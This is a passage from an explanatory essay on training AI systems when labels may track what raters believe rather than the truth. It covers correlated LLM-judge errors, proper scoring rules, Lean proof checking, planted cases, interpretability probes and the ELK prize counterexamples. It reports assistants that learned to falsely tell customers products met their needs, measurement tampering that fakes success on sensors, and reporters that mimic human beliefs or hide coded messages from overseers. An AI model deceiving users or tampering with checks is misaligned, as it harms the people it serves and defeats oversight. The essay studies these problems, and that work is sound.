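People's overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5 to 61.7 percent, but they corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. In a second condition, a Gemini model split each task into parts and filled in those where its confidence was high. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5 percent, but accuracy on the questions Gemini had got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. On unsafe agent plans, people working alone were right 89.7 percent of the time, compared with 81.2 and 84.9 percent with the two kinds of help.

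The study did not isolate the cause of these differences, and on two of the datasets both assistants lacked the web search that the models had when answering alone. But if the pattern carries over to training, AI help would move labels towards the helper's answer in cases where that answer is wrong. When the helper resembles the model being trained, those labels would reward mistakes the model already tends to make.

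### Labelers who make different mistakes

If three labelers are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. With five labelers the figure is 0.9 percent. If they all make the same mistakes, it stays at 10 percent however many people vote. More generally, if the errors of m judges have an average correlation of ρ, their average keeps a share

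1/m + (1 − 1/m) ρ

of the variance in a single judge's errors. As m grows, this share approaches ρ and not zero.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 language models answer questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. By one measure, the whole panel was worth about two independent votes. On one task, averaging the 32 judges still left 43.8 percent of a single judge's variance, and the calculated figure for an unlimited number of similar judges was about 42 percent. Replacing at most two models in the most accurate panels of five or seven made the errors more varied and slightly raised accuracy. The models removed were among the strongest, because the strongest models duplicated one another.

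Using judges from several companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

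A majority vote among models can miss answers that some of them get right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Disagreement among judges can warn trainers of a possible mistake, but according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), it gives no warning when every judge endorses the same error.

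Two models make more similar errors than a person and a model do. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the errors of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a person and a model. Always choosing correctly between the people's answer and Sonnet's would have given 78.0 percent accuracy, compared with 65.3 percent for Sonnet alone. No practical method came near that. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing, the best rule for choosing between person and model averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone. Jain and colleagues did better on factual claims by using the AI's confidence to decide whose rating to use.

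A vote therefore separates truth from belief only on mistakes that a minority makes. On mistakes that most labelers share, f stays at zero.

### Outcomes and proofs

Some questions can be scored without relying on anyone's belief about the answer. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model predicts an event using only information available at the time, and trainers score the prediction once the outcome is known. The score follows the real outcome even when most people expected a different one, so f is close to 1 on such questions.

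The score has to reward honest estimates. Rewards for being right encourage guessing, because a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses *proper scoring rules* to avoid this. One such rule gives a forecast p the reward

1 − (p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event has probability q, the average reward is highest at p = q.

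*AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents on the outcomes of events, warns that a proper scoring rule can stop being proper inside the training algorithm. A common algorithm samples several forecasts of the same event and rescales their rewards by how much they vary. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance, and the model produces forecasts of 60 and 90 percent. Under the scoring rule, the 60 percent forecast scores higher on average, 0.78 against 0.75. After rescaling, whichever forecast scores higher on the actual outcome gets +1 and the other gets −1. The 90 percent forecast scores higher whenever the event happens, which is 70 percent of the time, so training favours the overconfident forecast.

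*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that these rewards are also sparse and late, and that a model may already have read about a resolved event during pretraining. Rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that merely justifies what happened.

Trainers can shorten the wait by simulating outcomes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants that could see each product's features while the customer could not. An assistant rewarded for the customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation learned to claim falsely that products met the customer's requirements. For a second assistant, a language model simulated the purchase and its result before the customer gave a rating. A language model also played the customer while both assistants were trained. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one assistant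 or the other.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning whether the product fitted | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of choices that people regretted | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction ratings were nearly the same, so a developer who collected only those would have seen little difference. Liang and colleagues argue that the method can help even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the simulator's errors do not depend on what the assistant tells the customer, and the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. But a wrong simulator would still reward wrong choices. The researchers also expect the simple method to fall short where consequences unfold over many stages.

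Mathematics has the strictest check. In the programming language Lean, a small program called the kernel verifies each step of a proof, and persuasive wording cannot influence it. A proof that the kernel accepts establishes the formal statement, but someone first has to translate the problem into that statement. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited this translation step in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. Across 13 versions of five collections of problems, their automatic checks found 398 defects that a machine could certify, such as statements with a counterexample. Lean's subtraction on non-negative whole numbers gives 2 − 3 = 0, which can change a problem without anyone noticing. In one problem, the translated conditions contradicted each other, so any conclusion could be proved from them.

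The tied candidate here is "proves the formal statement". It goes wrong less often than a rater's belief does, and people can repair a bad translation once they find it. The checking software can fail too. Earlier versions of Lean had a bug, since fixed, that let through at least three proofs reported for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write proofs.

### Planted cases

Developers can also create cases whose answers they already know. For example, someone hides a fault in a program, and a labeler who does not know about the fault approves the program. The developer then labels the program "faulty", so the label matches the truth rather than the labeler's belief.

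Developers can plant cases that fool the labeler and label them correctly, but they need enough of them. Suppose ordinary labelers share misconceptions on 3 percent of questions, and 1,000 of every 100,000 labels are for planted cases. A model that reports what the labeler believes would fail to match the 1,000 planted labels, while one that reports the truth would fail to match 2,970 of the others. Planted cases would have to make up about 3 percent of the data, or count for more in the loss, for the truthful model to fit better. Even then, a model could fit every label by reporting the truth where a case looks planted and the labeler's belief everywhere else.

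*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger and colleagues, tests methods for detecting measurement tampering, which means making sensors or checks report success without achieving it. Each detector gets some trusted examples, without tampering, and many untrusted ones. It then has to tell real successes from fake ones among untrusted examples where every measurement looks good. The benchmark's builders know which successes are real but hide this from the detector.

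One of their methods uses clumsy tampering, where one sensor reports success and another reports failure, which shows that something has interfered with the measurements. The method trains a classifier on a model's internal activity to tell these contradictory examples from trusted ones. The aim is for the classifier to also recognise tampering that fools every sensor, and it sometimes does. Simple methods beat the baselines but left considerable room for improvement, and the researchers say that datasets closer to real tampering have yet to be built.

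Planted cases can contain only tricks that somebody thought of. The same limit applies when the vault operator tampers with the camera on purpose, and the operator's labels still fit a model that simulates a very thorough person.

### Written principles and AI judges

Developers can write down what they want and have an AI judge score answers against that text, instead of collecting people's impressions. This can separate approval from goodness where the written principle names the difference. For example, users tend to rate flattery highly, but a judge with a written rule against flattery can mark it down. The label then depends on how the judge interprets the rule. The gain is smaller for truth, because a judge with a rule to prefer accurate answers still has to work out which answer is accurate.

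Judges that apply the same text may also misjudge the same cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a cheaper, specialised kind of judge that applies written criteria. The researchers gave three stronger language models 83 cases that the specialised judge had got wrong with high confidence. On 82 of them, the middle verdict of the three was the same wrong answer. Because the sample was drawn only from errors, it can't show how common errors are. Some of the 83 may also be mistakes in the reference labels rather than in the judges' verdicts.

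Training with an AI judge can still make a model more accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes training a model on mathematics with a judge that sees no reference answers and estimates how sure it is. The model improved, while a control with random rewards gained only 0.65 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers measured accuracy against reference answers, not the judge's ratings, so the model had not merely learned to please the judge. On problems that the original model mostly failed, where trainers would most need a judge, the judge's rewards still added 1.9 points on one test but helped less than an answer key did.

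### Evidence from inside the network

Every remedy so far scores what a model does. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result covers only this kind of training, so it does not apply to training that uses a signal from inside the network. They suggest feedback from interpretability methods, which analyse a network's internal activity, as future work, but caution that an AI system may not have beliefs that anyone can read off directly.

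The usual procedure is to train a probe on questions with reliable answers, then use it on questions where labelers might be fooled. If the model knows about a fault the labeler missed, the probe can detect that knowledge. The experiment with Bob's mistakes is encouraging because probes often found the correct answer inside models that had learned to give his wrong one.

But the probe has its own tied pair, truth and common belief. They agree on the easy questions that supply its labels, so a probe that tracked what people would believe would fit those labels just as well. Training the probe on stories like the one about Anna's cup, in which a character's belief differs from the fact, could separate the two. Such a probe might still track the beliefs of the people who rate the model.

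Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when bad examples are rare. They used sequences of computer commands, some safe and some malicious, and scored methods by how often they ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one. When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, the only method that scored above 0.75 was a probe trained on comparisons of numbers, which does not depend on the mix of commands. The probe scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but 0.67 on one with 8 billion. In real use, developers would have no correct answers to check such a probe against, so it could fail without anyone knowing.

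Rewarding a model for satisfying a probe is riskier than using the probe only to monitor it, because training on that reward can change the internal activity the probe measures without removing the behaviour it was meant to detect.

### Proposals from the 2022 prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to train an honest reporter. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge). To win, a proposal had to survive every counterexample the Center had listed so far. The Center then gave a new counterexample for each family of winning proposals.

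Most of the proposals try to change the inductive bias by adding a penalty or reward that an honest reporter should satisfy more easily than a simulator. They supply no labelled cases on which the two differ.

| Proposal | Why honesty should win | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | A simulator gives the same answer whenever the camera footage is the same | The simulator uses the internal state as a source of random numbers and picks among the events a viewer would think possible |
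| Reward answers that help another AI | The real situation is useful information | The reporter hides a code in details that nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon |
| Penalise answers that change abruptly when the predictor's state changes a little | A simulator's answer flips once a theft is just too quick for the camera | If the predictor stores sentences, adding "not" is a tiny change to its state and a large change in the world |
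| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter may read | An honest reporter needs a few facts, while a simulator needs the observations | Sometimes it takes fewer facts to work out what a viewer will believe |
| Train reporters for a series of stronger and stronger predictors | Each step needs only a small change to an honest reporter | A predictor may start to represent the world in a new way, and simulating the viewer may then be simpler than learning a new translation |

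Other entrants proposed detecting a simulator by checking whether its internals resemble those of a model that predicts human behaviour. The Center answered that training could produce a scrambled simulator that works equally well but lacks this resemblance. The same argument counts against using probes as a training signal.

A few proposals supply distinguishing cases. One trains the reporter on the verdicts of increasingly careful judges, in the hope that it will extrapolate to the truth. The reporter might instead extrapolate to an even more careful judge who still misses some tampering. Another proposal trains the reporter in simulated worlds, where developers know every fact and so can label every case correctly. The Center doubts that anyone can build simulations varied and realistic enough, and thinks a reporter could be honest in them but not in the real world.

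These counterexamples mostly assume that simulating a viewer is simpler and faster than translating what the predictor knows. The Center expected one of the methods, which compresses the predictor's state, to produce honest translation in some places and imitation of people in others.

### Truth and goodness as targets

Trainers who want a model to learn truth can use some questions where the signal does not depend on what the rater believes, such as forecasts, proofs and planted faults. On those questions, "true" and "what a check would show" fit equally well, so it is still unclear which one the model will apply to questions that nobody can check. Experiments that train on easy questions and test on hard ones give mixed evidence about which one carries over.

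The shopping assistants offer a little more evidence. Liang and colleagues trained them only on conversations in a shop, then gave them general tests of truthfulness. On one set of tests for invented facts, where higher is better, the original model averaged 0.44, the model trained on immediate ratings 0.43 and the model trained on later ratings 0.50. Learning not to mislead customers apparently carried over to other subjects. But the researchers needed known answers to score these tests, so the results only show transfer from one kind of checkable question to another.

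It is not obvious what it would mean for a signal to follow goodness when there is no agreed way to check for it. It could mean that the signal follows people's judgment after they have lived with the result. That worked in the shop, where each customer had a stated requirement that the product either met or did not. It works less well for the closure of a clinic. Patients may get used to travelling further and rate the change as acceptable, but whether that makes the closure better than they first thought is itself a moral question. Later ratings also leave out people who died for lack of treatment.

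Another reading is that the signal follows what most people agree on. But even on simple questions about language, people may keep disagreeing however many votes are collected. For this reason, Li and colleagues used the full distribution of human answers as the standard in the 32-judge study. If 60 percent of people choose one answer, 30 percent a second and 10 percent a third, collecting more answers measures those shares more precisely but doesn't show that the 60 percent are right.

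Pooled ratings also depend on who gives them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask specialised questions and like the technical answers they get, while other users ask simpler questions and would not like technical answers. A model trained on the combined ratings may learn that technical language is good in itself. Trainers can correct this by recording who each rater is, or by assigning questions at random. They then know what each group prefers, but must still decide how much weight to give each group's preferences.

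A third option is to treat some questions about values as having no correct label. Canavan and colleagues did this for the comparison methods in their test, where they had correct answers to the mathematics. They trained a probe to score political claims 0.5, halfway between true and false. That avoids false confidence, but an AI that has to act cannot always answer 0.5, because it must either help to close the clinic or not.

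Much of what makes an outcome good or bad is factual, and the remedies for truth apply to that part. For example, trainers can find out whether the patients were healthier a year later. For the rest, developers can still collect distinguishing cases, such as plans that people approve at first and reject after a week's thought. But deciding that the later verdict is better takes a moral judgment that the data cannot supply.
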